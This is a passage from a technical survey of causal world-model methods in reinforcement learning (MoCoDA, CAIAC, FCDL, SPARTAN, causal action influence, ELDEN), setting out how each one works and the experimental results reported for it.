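|---|---|---|
| Original data | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| MoCoDA | 20.7% | 38.7% |
| MoCoDA, rebalanced for the task | 64.7% | 84.0% |
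| MoCoDA with a dense model | 14.0% | 29.3% |
| MoCoDA with a dense model, rebalanced | 15.3% | 26.0% |

Rebalancing means selecting combinations so that all pairs of box positions are about equally common. Without it, rare values become much rarer in combination. For example, if three independent parent sets each have a value that occurs in 10% of the data, those three values occur together in only 0.1% of the new data. Rebalancing improved results only with the factored model. With the dense model, the extra practice in unfamiliar positions probably trained the agent on wrong predictions.

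However, the agent had a lot of help. Pitis and colleagues wrote the masks by hand, treating the boxes as separate when they were more than 5 cm apart, and rebalanced the data using their knowledge of the final task. Two other learning algorithms failed with every dataset. Pitis and colleagues also note that MoCoDA does not produce strict counterfactuals, because it generates whole transitions from scratch instead of keeping part of a recorded event.

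### CAIAC: swapping what the agent does not influence

*Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the search for the mask. Its method, CAIAC, assumes that interactions between objects are rare enough to ignore, so it only has to determine whether the robot's action can affect each object at a given moment. To do this, it computes a measure called causal action influence, described in a later section, and compares the result with a threshold.

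If the robot cannot influence an object in either of two recorded transitions, CAIAC may swap the object's motion between them. Unlike CoDA, it does not check the new combination, because the learned measure could be wrong in situations unlike its training data. Armengol Urpí and colleagues accept that a small fraction of the new transitions may be impossible. For instance, a swap could put a cube in the path of the robot's hand but leave the hand's motion unchanged.

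The CAIAC experiments used a simulated kitchen and recorded demonstrations by people who controlled a robot arm remotely. In the first experiment, a cabinet was always open when the demonstrators opened the microwave and always closed when they moved the kettle. At test time, the cabinet was closed. Without extra data, the robot failed to open the microwave, but with CAIAC it opened the microwave as reliably as it moved the kettle. With CoDA, its success rate on the microwave was about 0.2.

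The larger experiment used all the demonstrations. Each test started with the objects not involved in the task in random states half the time, whereas every demonstration had started with the same arrangement. These are average success rates over ten runs:

| Task | CAIAC | CoDA | No extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Microwave | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Burner | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
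| Sliding cabinet | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Light switch | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hinged cabinet | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

CAIAC was clearly better on the first three tasks. Its lead on the sliding cabinet is within the margin of error, and no method really solved the last two tasks. Armengol Urpí and colleagues attribute the failures to the order in which the demonstrations handled the objects. About 60% began with the microwave, 30% with the kettle and 10% with the burner, so the data never showed the arm going from its starting position to any of the other three objects. Swapping can change the arm's surroundings but can't add arm movements that weren't recorded.

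CoDA did poorly because the transformer's attention weights didn't match the real influences. In a separate block-pushing task, the weights didn't even show that an object's position affects its own next position. Armengol Urpí and colleagues used their own implementation of CoDA, which could explain part of the difference, but they also note that CoDA's earlier success in a similar pushing task relied on the hand-written rule.

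Two features of the experiments weaken the claim that CAIAC works from a fixed dataset alone. The robot's actions in the kitchen demonstrations varied too little to measure influence, so the researchers collected additional data with random actions, which they also gave to the CoDA baselines. They chose each method's influence threshold by how well the trained robot performed on the task, which requires running the robot.

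Other tests suggest that the extra data help when the real data cover too few combinations. In one task, four cubes stood in a line in training but were scattered at test time. CAIAC had a high success rate and the other methods did poorly. In a task with two cubes and no such shift, CAIAC helped only when the agent had 20% of the 20,000 recorded episodes, because the full set already covered enough combinations. In the microwave experiment, results improved as the share of synthetic data rose to 90%, but got worse and less consistent when the robot trained on synthetic data alone.

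### Null counterfactuals: choosing which relabelled goals to keep

Local graphs can also help an agent choose among data it already has. Hindsight experience replay has a weakness when the goal concerns an object. If a robot has to push a block to a target but never touches it, relabelling the attempt makes the block's unchanged position the goal, so the robot gets credit for not moving the block. Early in training most attempts are like this, and the agent mainly learns to leave the block alone. Checking whether the object has moved would not always help, because in air hockey, for example, the puck moves even when the player misses it.

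Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, keep a relabelled attempt only if the agent affected the target object. They define an interaction by what would have happened if an object had not been there. For example, a paddle interacts with a puck at a given step if removing the paddle would change the probability of the puck's next state.

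To estimate this, they train a dynamics model that can predict with any subset of the objects present. For each recorded step, they compute

log p(what happened to the puck | all objects) − log p(what happened to the puck | all objects except the paddle)

and infer an interaction if the difference exceeds a threshold. The calculation resembles CDL's test for an edge, but CDL averages the difference over the whole dataset, whereas here each step has its own answer. The meaning of the missing input also differs. CDL's reduced model doesn't know where the paddle is and has to allow for the possibility that it is nearby, whereas this model predicts what happens with no paddle at all.

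Learning such a model properly requires recordings in which some objects are absent, and only one of the test environments provided them. In the others, Chuck and colleagues used steps in which an object's next state was easy to predict from its own current state, as when a puck keeps its velocity. They assumed that nothing was acting on the object in those steps and trained the model as if other objects, chosen at random, were absent. In many environments, interactions occurred in only 0.01% to 0.5% of steps, so they also sampled hard-to-predict steps more often, so that these made up about 20% of the training data.

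The table shows how often three methods misjudged whether an interaction occurred, using physical contact as the true answer. Half of the test cases were interactions, so always giving the same answer would be wrong 50% of the time. JACI is an earlier method by several of the same researchers, and CoDA uses the attention method.

| Environment | Null counterfactuals | JACI | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
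| Two colliding shapes | 4.5% | 15.3% | 28.6% |
| Six colliding shapes | 7.4% | 30.6% | 18.4% |
| Air hockey | 11.3% | 16.9% | 39.8% |
| Pushing a block | 5.1% | 6.2% | 43.7% |
| Kitchen | 7.2% | 19.7% | 21.8% |

The attention method's errors are consistent with what Armengol Urpí and colleagues found in their own experiments. The new method also had trouble in an artificial environment where a variable could depend on up to six others. It was wrong 25% of the time there, about as often as JACI.

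To filter the attempts, the algorithm links the graphs of successive steps and looks for a path from the agent's action to the target object. For example, the action moves the paddle, and a few steps later the paddle hits the puck. If the algorithm finds a path, it sets the new goal to a state of the target object from a time when the agent had influenced it. Otherwise, it doesn't relabel the attempt. A single false edge can create a false path, so in the environments with obstacles Chuck and colleagues checked only whether the object the agent controls directly had touched the target.

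Agents that used the filter learned at least as fast as the alternatives, and up to four times as fast, across shape-pushing, air hockey, robot pushing and kitchen tasks, with five runs each. In the tasks where the researchers tried both, learned interactions worked about as well as true contacts, despite the errors in the table. Mistakes probably matter less here than in CoDA because the filter only decides which real attempts to relabel and never creates a transition that could not happen. Chuck and colleagues expect the filter to help less in tasks such as walking, where interactions between objects matter little, and warn that it could do harm in driving or drone navigation, where the agent should avoid contact.

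## FCDL and SPARTAN: learning graphs that change with the situation

CoDA and its successors use local graphs to prepare training data. A dynamics model can also use them directly, by predicting each variable from only the inputs that matter in the current situation. Hwang, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning with Quantization for Improving Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a home robot. While a door is closed, only objects in the same room are relevant to each other, but when it is open, any object may matter. A global graph must include the links between rooms even when the door is closed, so a model built on it can pick up spurious correlations between them. Their method, Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning (FCDL), learns the dynamics together with a graph that changes with the state. Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2025), in *SPARTAN*,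 do the same for scenes made of objects, using a transformer.

### Why one transition does not reveal its graph

A box affects a rolling ball if a different position of the box would have changed the ball's path. A recorded transition contains only one position of the box, so to decide whether there is an edge from the box to the ball, a method has to compare the transition with similar ones in which the box was elsewhere. It also has to choose which transitions count as similar. If it pools all of them, it gets the global graph, as CDL does, and if it pools too few, it can't distinguish an irrelevant input from one that happened not to vary.

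Some methods, such as NCD (Hwang et al., 2023), leave this decision to a neural network that maps each state and action directly to a mask. The network may give different graphs to two states in the same situation, and nothing limits how many graphs it can produce. Hwang and colleagues argue that this makes it unclear when a learned edge holds, and that such networks tend to overfit. They grant that the approach is simple and efficient, and that its output is useful for guiding exploration.

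### Thresholding a model's derivatives

Another way to get a graph for each state is to train a dynamics model and compute its Jacobian, the table of partial derivatives ∂s′ⱼ/∂sᵢ, at that state. If moving the box slightly doesn't change the predicted position of the ball, the corresponding entry is zero. The graph has an edge wherever an entry's magnitude exceeds a small threshold. This fits CoDA's definition of a local graph, in which an edge also depends on whether a slight change in an input would change the output.

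However, the derivatives describe the trained model, which may be wrong about the environment. For the lever and the gauge, the minimum-norm model was ŷ = ½x + ½z, so both derivatives are ½ and any threshold either keeps both inputs or removes both. Training therefore has to discourage unnecessary dependence. ELDEN, a 2023 exploration method by two of CDL's creators and others, does this by also minimising the size of the derivatives. In an earlier version of their *SPARTAN* paper (2024), Lei and colleagues object that this takes too much computation beyond simple tasks with named state variables. The penalty is itself made of derivatives, so each training step has to differentiate twice.

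The threshold also depends on units. If a researcher records the box's position in millimetres instead of metres, the derivative with respect to it shrinks by a factor of 1,000, although the position's influence is the same. Colours and switches are also a problem because they can't change slightly. A derivative with respect to a colour describes how the network fills the gap between two values, where no data constrains it.

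### FCDL: a codebook of graphs

FCDL limits the number of graphs. It divides all combinations of state and action into at most K regions, with K = 16 in the main experiments, and learns one graph for each region. With K = 1 it would learn a single global graph, as CDL does, and with unlimited K it would be like NCD. It processes each transition in four steps:

1. A network called the encoder turns the state and action into a vector h.
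2. FCDL compares h with K stored vectors, called codes, and picks the nearest one, e. The codes together form the codebook.
3. A second network, the decoder, turns e into a table of edge probabilities, from which FCDL draws a mask of zeros and ones.
4. The dynamics model predicts each next-step variable from the inputs that the mask allows.

Suppose there are two codes, (1, 0) for a graph in which the box affects the ball and (0, 1) for one in which it does not. If the encoder outputs h = (0.2, 0.9), its squared distances to the codes are 1.45 and 0.05. FCDL picks (0, 1), and the dynamics model predicts the ball without using the box's state. States whose vectors are closest to the same code form one region and share that code's graph.

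FCDL trains all these parts together by minimising

−log p̂(s′ | s, a, mask) + λ · (number of edges in the mask) + ‖sg[h] − e‖² + β · ‖h − sg[e]‖²

The log term measures prediction error, and the λ term is the sparsity penalty. In the two squared distances, sg means that training treats the bracketed vector as a constant, so one distance moves each code towards the encoder outputs assigned to it and the other moves the encoder outputs towards their codes. Hwang and colleagues set λ to 0.001 and β to 0.25.

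Picking the nearest code has no useful derivative, because a slight change in h usually doesn't change which code is nearest. FCDL therefore copies the gradient at e directly to h. If a transition is in the wrong region, the wrong graph causes a large prediction error. The gradient then changes h substantially, and the transition may move to another code at the next step. The prediction error can therefore correct both the graphs and the boundaries between regions.

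The dynamics model also receives the region's number, so it can apply different functions in two regions with the same graph. This would help with the icy room, where CoDA's masks were the same but the physics differed. But the encoder computes the region from all the variables, including those that the mask removes, so with 16 codes the region's number can carry up to 4 bits of information about the removed variables at every step.

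### What the theory guarantees

The theory concerns a score, which is the average log-likelihood of the data minus λ times the average number of edges. Hwang and colleagues make the usual assumptions, including a fully observed state without hidden common causes, and extend faithfulness to every region. They also assume that the model can represent the true dynamics. They then prove three results, provided that λ is small enough:

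- For any fixed division into regions, the graphs with the highest score are the true local graphs of those regions.
- If the division is free as well, the best one has the fewest edges on average among all divisions into K regions.
- If the environment has H situations with distinct graphs, and K is at least H, the best division never mixes two situations in one region. It may split one situation among several codes.

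The proofs compare scores assuming perfect knowledge of the data distribution, so they do not show that gradient descent on a finite dataset finds the best division.

The third result also requires the graph of each situation to stay the same in every part of that situation that has positive probability. This requirement fails if a variable with only a few possible values has any influence. For instance, an object's colour never varies among the states in which the object is blue, so it has no edges there. The result therefore does not cover environments whose state variables are all colours, such as one of the two in which Hwang and colleagues tested FCDL. In such an environment, a codebook could also reduce its edge count by sorting states by the colour of one influential object, even if the sorting had nothing to do with the situations of interest.

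The score treats rare effects better than a global mask does. In the lamp example, where the wire is connected in 2% of states, a global mask gains an average of 0.01 bits per step from the edge but incurs the full penalty λ. If FCDL has a separate region for the connected wire, it incurs λ only in that region. The gain and the penalty are then both weighted by 2%, so the edge is worth keeping whenever λ is below 0.53 bits.

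Finding the region is harder than keeping the edge because a graph with surplus edges can predict as well as the true local graph on data like the training data. Only the sparsity penalty then rewards dividing the states correctly. With λ = 0.001, removing six surplus edges improves the objective by just 0.006 per step in the affected states.

### Tests in which some inputs stop mattering

Hwang and colleagues built two environments in which the graph changes. One is a version of the chemical environment with ten coloured objects. Colours spread according to a sparse graph if the first object, the root, is red, and according to the full graph otherwise. In one setting the sparse graph is a fork, in which only the root affects the other objects, and in a second setting it is a chain. The agent sees every colour during training. At test time the root is always red, and the agent sees heavy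 noise in place of the colours of two, four or six objects. It has to bring the remaining objects to target colours, and the noisy objects are irrelevant to this task.

In the second environment, Magnetic, a robot arm has to reach a moving ball on a table that also holds a box. The ball and the box can each be red or black, and the box attracts the ball only if both are red. At test time one of them is black, and the box's position comes from a distribution with a standard deviation of 100, while the table is less than one unit wide.

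All the models used the same planning algorithm and knew the true reward function. Hwang and colleagues reran CDL from its public code, trying five thresholds, and also tested a model that used the true global graph. The table gives average reward per episode over eight runs. The maximum is 25, because an episode has 25 steps worth up to 1 each.

| | Fork, training | Fork, 2 noisy | Fork, 6 noisy | Magnetic, training | Magnetic, test |
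|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 19.0 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 8.4 | 0.9 |
| Graph neural network | 18.6 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 0.9 |
| CDL | 19.0 | 9.4 | 9.5 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| True global graph | 19.6 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| NCD | 19.3 | 11.0 | 10.3 | 8.5 | 1.3 |
| FCDL | 19.3 | 15.3 | 13.6 | 8.5 | 4.8 |

The model with the true global graph did no better than CDL under shift, so errors in CDL's graph don't explain its weakness here. The global graph includes every edge needed when the root isn't red or the objects are magnetic, and noise enters the predictions through those edges. FCDL's lead over this model is the paper's clearest evidence for local graphs.

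The protection was only partial. With two noisy objects in the fork setting, FCDL predicted the colours of the clean objects with 66% accuracy, compared with 36% for CDL, 34% for the true global graph and 42% for NCD. Guessing would give about 20%. But FCDL reached 89% without noise, and a model that always used the right local graph should have lost almost nothing. With six noisy objects, FCDL fell to 49%, compared with 42% for CDL. One likely cause is that the encoder also reads the noisy objects, so noise can send a state to the wrong region. In one run with four codes, most of the noisy states still reached the code whose graph matched the fork. Other runs may have been less successful, since FCDL's accuracy with two noisy objects had a standard deviation of 12 points. Its test reward of 4.8 in Magnetic also had a large standard deviation, 3.0.

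Hwang and colleagues measured graph recovery by structural Hamming distance, the number of edges that must be added or removed to turn the learned graph into the true one. In Magnetic, when there is no magnetic force, the global graph has six surplus edges, so its distance from the true local graph is 6. FCDL came closer to the true graph than NCD on both familiar and shifted states, though the paper plots these distances without giving the numbers. In the paper's detailed example, NCD's graph kept three of the six surplus edges on familiar states and was completely wrong on shifted ones.

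As in CDL's tests, the shift changes only inputs that the correct model ignores. The researchers also designed both environments to have the kind of structure FCDL looks for, so the results show that FCDL can find this structure where it exists, but not how common it is.

### How much the codebook size and the penalty matter

Hwang and colleagues repeated the fork tests with different numbers of codes. Each cell gives the mean reward and the standard deviation.

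| Codes | 2 noisy | 4 noisy | 6 noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.4 ± 5.4 | 12.9 ± 5.6 | 13.0 ± 5.3 |
| 4 | 15.7 ± 4.1 | 16.5 ± 3.4 | 12.4 ± 2.8 |
| 8 | 15.0 ± 1.2 | 15.0 ± 2.6 | 13.4 ± 2.7 |
| 16 | 15.3 ± 2.5 | 14.7 ± 1.7 | 13.6 ± 2.6 |
| 32 | 16.1 ± 1.4 | 14.4 ± 1.4 | 14.8 ± 2.1 |

Every codebook size did better on average than CDL, which scored between 8.2 and 9.5. Two codes should be enough, because the environment has two situations, but training with two was often unstable. In failed runs, transitions kept switching between the two codes, and both ended up with the global graph. Spare codes seem to prevent this, and they use little memory. Hwang and colleagues also tried penalty strengths of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 and found little difference in performance. CDL's results depended more on its threshold, but the penalty's task is easier in these environments, because the situations are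 common and their graphs differ by many edges.

If a codebook has fewer codes than there are situations, some situations must share a code. When Hwang and colleagues tried a single code in Magnetic, which has two situations, the model learned the global graph with all six surplus edges. Tasks with many objects could easily need more than 16 codes. Five objects form ten pairs, and if each pair may or may not be touching, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible graphs. FCDL has to store a complete graph for each code, so it can't combine what it learned about different pairs in separate experiences. Hwang and colleagues leave finding an efficient structure for many situations to future work.

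### SPARTAN: gates between objects

SPARTAN avoids this limit by deciding separately whether each pair of objects is connected. It represents each object in a scene as a vector, called a token. In a standard transformer, attention weights can be small but are never exactly zero, so every object can slightly influence every prediction. SPARTAN uses hard attention, which adds a gate for each pair of tokens in each layer. The network computes the probability that a gate is open from the contents of the two tokens, then opens it at random with that probability. A closed gate lets no information through. Because the contents change as objects move, a ball can be connected to a wall when they collide and disconnected a moment later.

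A graph for the whole network has to take all the layers into account, because information can travel through an intermediate token. Suppose that in a game of Pong the ball's token reads the paddle's in the first layer, and the score's token reads the ball's in the second. The score then depends on the paddle, although no gate connects them directly. Let A₁ and A₂ be the tables of open gates in the two layers, with a 1 in row i and column j if token i reads token j. Each token also keeps its own content from layer to layer, which adds the identity matrix I. The paths through both layers are then (A₂ + I)(A₁ + I):

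| | From paddle | From ball | From score |
|---|---|---|---|
| To paddle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| To ball | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| To score | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each entry counts the open paths from one token to another, and the graph has an edge wherever the count is at least one. The order of the layers matters. If the score token attended to the ball token in the first layer, before the ball token had attended to the paddle token, there would be no path from paddle to score. CoDA also multiplied attention across layers, but its weights were never zero, so it needed a threshold to determine which products counted as edges.

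The sparsity penalty applies to the expected total of this path table. Lei and colleagues do not choose a fixed penalty strength. They minimise the expected number of edges under the constraint that the average prediction error stays below a target τ, which they set to the error of a fully connected model. The training objective is

(error − τ) + (number of edges) / λ

and λ adjusts itself during training. While the error is above the target, λ grows and the edges cost almost nothing, so the model concentrates on learning the dynamics. Once the error falls below the target, λ shrinks and the model starts to close unnecessary gates. In their training curves, the number of edges first rises and then gradually falls, while the error stays low.

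This replaces a setting that has no natural scale with one that has a clear meaning, but it requires training a dense model first to find τ. The constraint also applies only to the average error, so a model that beats the target in common situations can drop an edge that matters only in a rare one and still meet the constraint.

### Results on Pong, moving objects and traffic

Lei and colleagues tested SPARTAN on prediction from recorded data, without an agent or a reward. In two simulated environments, Interventional Pong and CREATE, the model receives images and the true outline of each object. CREATE contains coloured balls that bounce off walls, climb ladders and shoot out of cannons. The third dataset, from the Waymo self-driving project, consists of real traffic scenes, each with roughly 50 vehicles and 800 map lines, and the model predicts how one vehicle will move over the next nine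 seconds.

The baselines were a transformer without gates and a model with one learned global graph, similar to a global sparsity mask. They did not include CDL or FCDL. Lower is better for both measures in the table.

| | SPARTAN | Transformer | Global graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, prediction error | 8.60 | 8.83 | 11.36 |
| CREATE, prediction error | 246.6 | 265.5 | 277.4 |
| Traffic, prediction error | 0.52 | 0.51 | – |
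| Pong, graph distance | 1.51 | 6.37 | 5.42 |
| CREATE, graph distance | 1.17 | 6.29 | 8.77 |
| Traffic, graph distance | 6.84 | 10.6 | – |

The transformer predicted almost as well as SPARTAN, but its graph was much less accurate, even though Lei and colleagues gave it the attention threshold that best matched the true graph. Again, good prediction on familiar data did not mean the graph was correct. The traffic distances are less reliable than the others because the "true" graphs there are people's opinions about which vehicles mattered to the driver. Lei and colleagues treat them only as a rough reference.

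SPARTAN's gains contrast with the results of *Learning Local Causal World Models with State Space Models and Attention*, where a transformer with a sparsity penalty still had most of its wrong edges. SPARTAN's hard gates or its constraint might explain the difference, but so might the different environments.

To measure robustness, the researchers removed objects that were not parents of the one being predicted and recorded how much the prediction error changed. SPARTAN's error changed much less than the plain transformer's. The global graph was also robust in Pong, where the graph is nearly the same at every step, but it did worse than SPARTAN in CREATE, where the graph depends on the situation. In traffic, limiting each vehicle's attention to its nearest neighbours helped the transformer, but SPARTAN remained more robust. Distance is a poor guide to which vehicles matter, since a car far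 ahead in the same lane may matter more than a nearby one going the other way.

Lei and colleagues also changed the physics, for example by adding gravity to one side of the Pong field. SPARTAN represented such changes with an extra token, which it adjusted to fit five recorded sequences from the new environment. Its errors were lower than those of a transformer retrained on the same sequences. For changes that had occurred in training, it often did as well as if it had been given the correct change. The new combinations in the tests were made up of familiar changes, such as altered gravity together with altered bouncing. Lei and colleagues expect the method to fail if objects start to behave in a completely new way, for example if a ball teleports, because no value of the token would describe the behaviour. With enough data, ordinary retraining could still learn it.

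SPARTAN has no theorems like FCDL's, and Lei and colleagues say it is an open question under what conditions local graphs can be recovered in scenes with varying numbers of objects. SPARTAN also takes longer to train. The traffic model took almost two weeks on four GPUs, compared with less than one week for the transformer it was built on.

### Agents that build the graph step by step

FCDL and SPARTAN learn from whatever data they receive, and FCDL initially collected its data with a random policy. Such a policy may seldom reach situations with unusual graphs, which would leave both methods without the transitions they need to learn those graphs. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* addresses this by adding exploration to a codebook like FCDL's. Each code, which the paper calls a meta state, has its own table of edge probabilities. A curiosity-driven policy intervenes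 in the environment to find situations that activate different graphs and to test the edges within each graph, whereas CDL's exploration reward was used to learn a single graph. The agent uses the new transitions to update the graphs and the world model together.

*Causal Process Models* (2025) treats the discovery of a changing graph as a reinforcement learning problem, in which an agent chooses edges through a sequence of actions. An edge is either on or off, so its choice has no derivative, and FCDL has to train its masks with a smooth approximation to the random draw. The agent in *Causal Process Models* avoids this problem because it needs only a reward for the edges it chose. Learning this way is usually noisier, though, because the reward measures how good the whole choice was and does not identify which edge was wrong.

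Outside reinforcement learning, researchers have also studied graphs that change with time instead of with the state. *Coarse-to-Fine Learning of Dynamic Causal Structures* (2026) slides a window along a time series, uses a convolutional network to produce one table of edge strengths for each window position, and fills in the steps between positions by linear interpolation. This suits influences that strengthen or fade gradually, but not collisions. The edge between two colliding balls appears and disappears within a step or two, and interpolation would spread it over the steps before and after. To plan, an agent also needs to know which graph will hold in a state it has only imagined, and a graph tied to a moment in a recording does not provide this.

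## Causal action influence: measuring what an agent can affect

FCDL and SPARTAN learn the local graph of a whole scene. An agent deciding where to explore can start with the narrower question of which objects its next action can affect. A robot arm can move a block only when the block is within reach, which is seldom the case early in training. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius, 2021) introduces causal action influence (CAI), a number for each state and object that measures whether the agent's action can affect the object. CAIAC later used CAI to decide which objects' motions it could swap.

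### Influence in bits

The CAI of an object j in state s is the mutual information between the action and the object's next value s′ⱼ, with the state held fixed:

Cʲ(s) = average over actions a of KL( p(s′ⱼ | s, a) ‖ p(s′ⱼ | s) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p ‖ q), is the average of log(p/q) when outcomes follow p, and it is zero only if p and q are the same. Here it compares the prediction when the action is known with the prediction when it is unknown.

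Suppose a gripper has two equally likely actions, push left and push right. If the block is out of reach, it stays still after either action, so knowing the action doesn't help predict the block's motion and the CAI is 0 bits. If the gripper touches the block, each push moves it in a different direction. Each direction has a probability of 1/2 when the action is unknown, and the direction the block moves has a probability of 1 when the action is known. The gain is log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit for each action, so the CAI is 1 bit.

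| Situation | Block goes left after a left push | Block goes left after a right push | CAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of reach, block at rest | never | never | 0 bits |
| Out of reach, table jolts the block left or right at random | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Touching, reliable push | 100% | 0% | 1 bit |
| Touching, push goes the wrong way 10% of the time | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |

The second row shows why uncertainty about the block is not enough. CAI counts only the part of the uncertainty that the action resolves.

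CAI scores each state separately instead of averaging over all states as CDL does, so a rare contact scores as high as a common one, provided the model has learned what contact does.

The score also depends on how the agent chooses its actions. An agent that always pushes left would score 0 even while touching the block. Seitzer and colleagues therefore calculate CAI as if the agent chose actions uniformly at random. They prove that if the next value depends on the action under any policy, it also depends on the action under every policy that gives all actions some chance, so a uniform policy is enough to detect influence.

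CAI measures influence in a state, so it cannot identify a particular action as a cause. A robot that is next to a block and moves its hand away still has influence over the block in that state, because a different action would have moved the block.

### Estimating the score

The agent doesn't know the true probabilities, so Seitzer and colleagues train a neural network to predict the object's next position from the state and action. The network outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution. To score a state, they draw K random actions and make a prediction for each. The average of these K distributions approximates the prediction from the state alone, and the score is the mean KL divergence of the K predictions from that average.

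With K = 64, the score can't exceed log₂ 64 = 6 bits. If only one of the 64 actions moves the block, the score is about 0.12 bits. A state where the arm barely reaches the block therefore gets a low score, and whether it counts as influence depends on the threshold.

Seitzer and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that picks up a block. Their ground truth was a rule based on how far the gripper could move in one step. The table gives averages over five random seeds. Random guessing would give an area under the ROC curve of 0.5.

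| Method | Area under the ROC curve | Best F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Uncertainty about the block's next position | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Actual contact, from the simulator | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Transformer attention, as in CoDA | 0.46 | 0.62 |

Contact did worse than CAI because it misses states in which the arm could have touched the block but didn't. The test was fairly easy, since the arm had influence in 45% of the states. On data from a random policy, the arm had influence in 3.3% of the states, which made the task harder for all the methods, and CAI's accuracy fell. CAI also missed some states in which the gripper hovered close to the block after touching it.

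### Three uses in robot learning

Seitzer and colleagues then used CAI to speed up learning on tasks with a simulated arm: pushing a block to a target, picking it up and placing it, and doing the same on a table that turns periodically. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the target. The baseline combined hindsight experience replay with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a model-free algorithm. All results come from ten runs.

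Adding CAI to the reward encourages the agent to seek states in which it can affect the block. With no task reward, the agent learned to grasp the block, lift it and hold it in the air within 2,000 episodes. With both rewards, it reached 60% success on pick and place four times as fast as the baseline. If the bonus is too large, it outweighs the task reward.

CAI can also guide exploration. In these experiments, 30% of the agent's actions were exploratory, which normally means random. Instead, the agent can sample several actions and take the one whose predicted outcome differs most from the average. When one action in 64 reaches the block, that action has a divergence of 6 bits and the others have about 0.02 bits each, so the agent would choose to touch the block. Choosing exploratory actions this way roughly doubled sample efficiency, and adding the bonus helped further. A bonus for disagreement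 among an ensemble of dynamics models was a viable alternative.

The third use is in replay, where an agent learns repeatedly from stored episodes. Seitzer and colleagues rank the episodes by total CAI and sample them in proportion to the inverse of their rank, so the second-ranked episode is sampled half as often as the first. Within an episode, they sample all states equally, because the value of reaching the block has to spread back to the states that led there. This method reached 60% success 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast as prioritized experience replay, which samples transitions with large learning errors more often. It also matched or beat a method that used the simulator's physics to calculate how much energy the arm had transferred to the block.

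Of the three uses, replay helped most on its own. Combinations of two or three made the agent 4 to 10 times as sample-efficient on pick and place, and with all three it reached 95% success in 3,000 episodes. However, a training run took about 8 hours with CAI and replay priority, compared with about 4 for the baseline.

These gains depend on the researchers having given the agent named state variables and specified the block as the object to influence. Seitzer and colleagues also report that deep networks sometimes fail to learn the link between actions and objects, which makes the score wrong.

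Later researchers have applied CAI to other problems. *CAIMAN* (2025) uses it to encourage exploration in robots that have to move around while handling objects. *Causal-Aware Intelligent QoE Optimization for VR Interaction with Adaptive Keyframe Extraction* (2025) combines it with DDPG to improve virtual-reality interaction. In that study, the original version, which chose exploratory actions by their influence, failed to converge, so the researchers left it out of their results and explored with random noise instead. Choosing actions by CAI may therefore not help in every task.

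### Empowerment, and influence that serves no purpose

CAI is closely related to empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005 as a measure of an agent's control over its future. Empowerment is the maximum mutual information between actions and a future state over all ways of choosing actions. Suppose a gripper touching the block has four actions, one that pushes it left and three that push it right. Choosing uniformly gives 0.81 bits. Choosing the left push half the time gives 1 bit, which is the empowerment. CAI skips the search for the best policy, which makes it easier to compute and a lower bound on one-step empowerment. It also measures control over one object, whereas empowerment covers the whole state, including the gripper's own position.

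A reward for information about actions can be misleading if the agent's own policy creates the information. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda, gives the example of a dealer who stacks random cards on a table while a robot waves left for a red card and right for a black one. Anyone can later work out from the stack how the robot waved, so the reward is 1 bit per card, although the robot had no effect on the cards. CAI would give 0 bits because it replaces the robot's policy with random waves, which are unrelated to the cards.

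A stricter reward that excludes copying can still encourage pointless activity. If the robot has a notebook, it gets the most reward by writing symbols at random, since each symbol is a change it caused. CAI would also reward this if somebody chose the notebook as the target object. The bonus also doesn't fade with experience, so an agent that has fully learned to hold a block gets as much for holding it the thousandth time as the first.

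### ELDEN: rewarding doubt about whether objects interact

*ELDEN* (Hu, Stone and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which seeking influence stops an agent from completing its task. A robot has to put a meatball in a pot and cook it on a stove. While the robot holds the pot, it controls both the pot and the meatball. It loses that control when it puts the pot on the stove, so an influence bonus discourages the step that would cook the meatball. A one-step measure of the action's influence also leaves out the stove's effect on the meatball, because that effect is a causal edge between two objects.

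Curiosity bonuses instead reward prediction errors, so the agent may keep rolling the meatball because its motion is hard to predict. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) describes a purer case, in which an agent can keep a random display running and continue to earn a prediction-based reward, although it already knows how random the display is and learns nothing about the world.

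ELDEN rewards the agent for uncertainty about whether one object affects another, but not for uncertainty about how. It trains five dynamics models and extracts a local graph from each by thresholding its partial derivatives. The bonus is the variance of each edge across the five graphs, averaged over all edges. For example, if two graphs include an edge from stove to meatball and three don't, that edge's variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and if all five agree, it is 0.

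The three bonuses would respond to the kitchen roughly as follows:

| Situation | Influence | Prediction error | ELDEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm holds the pot after much practice | high | low | low |
| The meatball rolls around in the pot | high if the arm holds the pot | high | low |
| The pot stands on the hot stove for the first time | low, because the arm has let go | high until the model learns the effect | high until the models agree |

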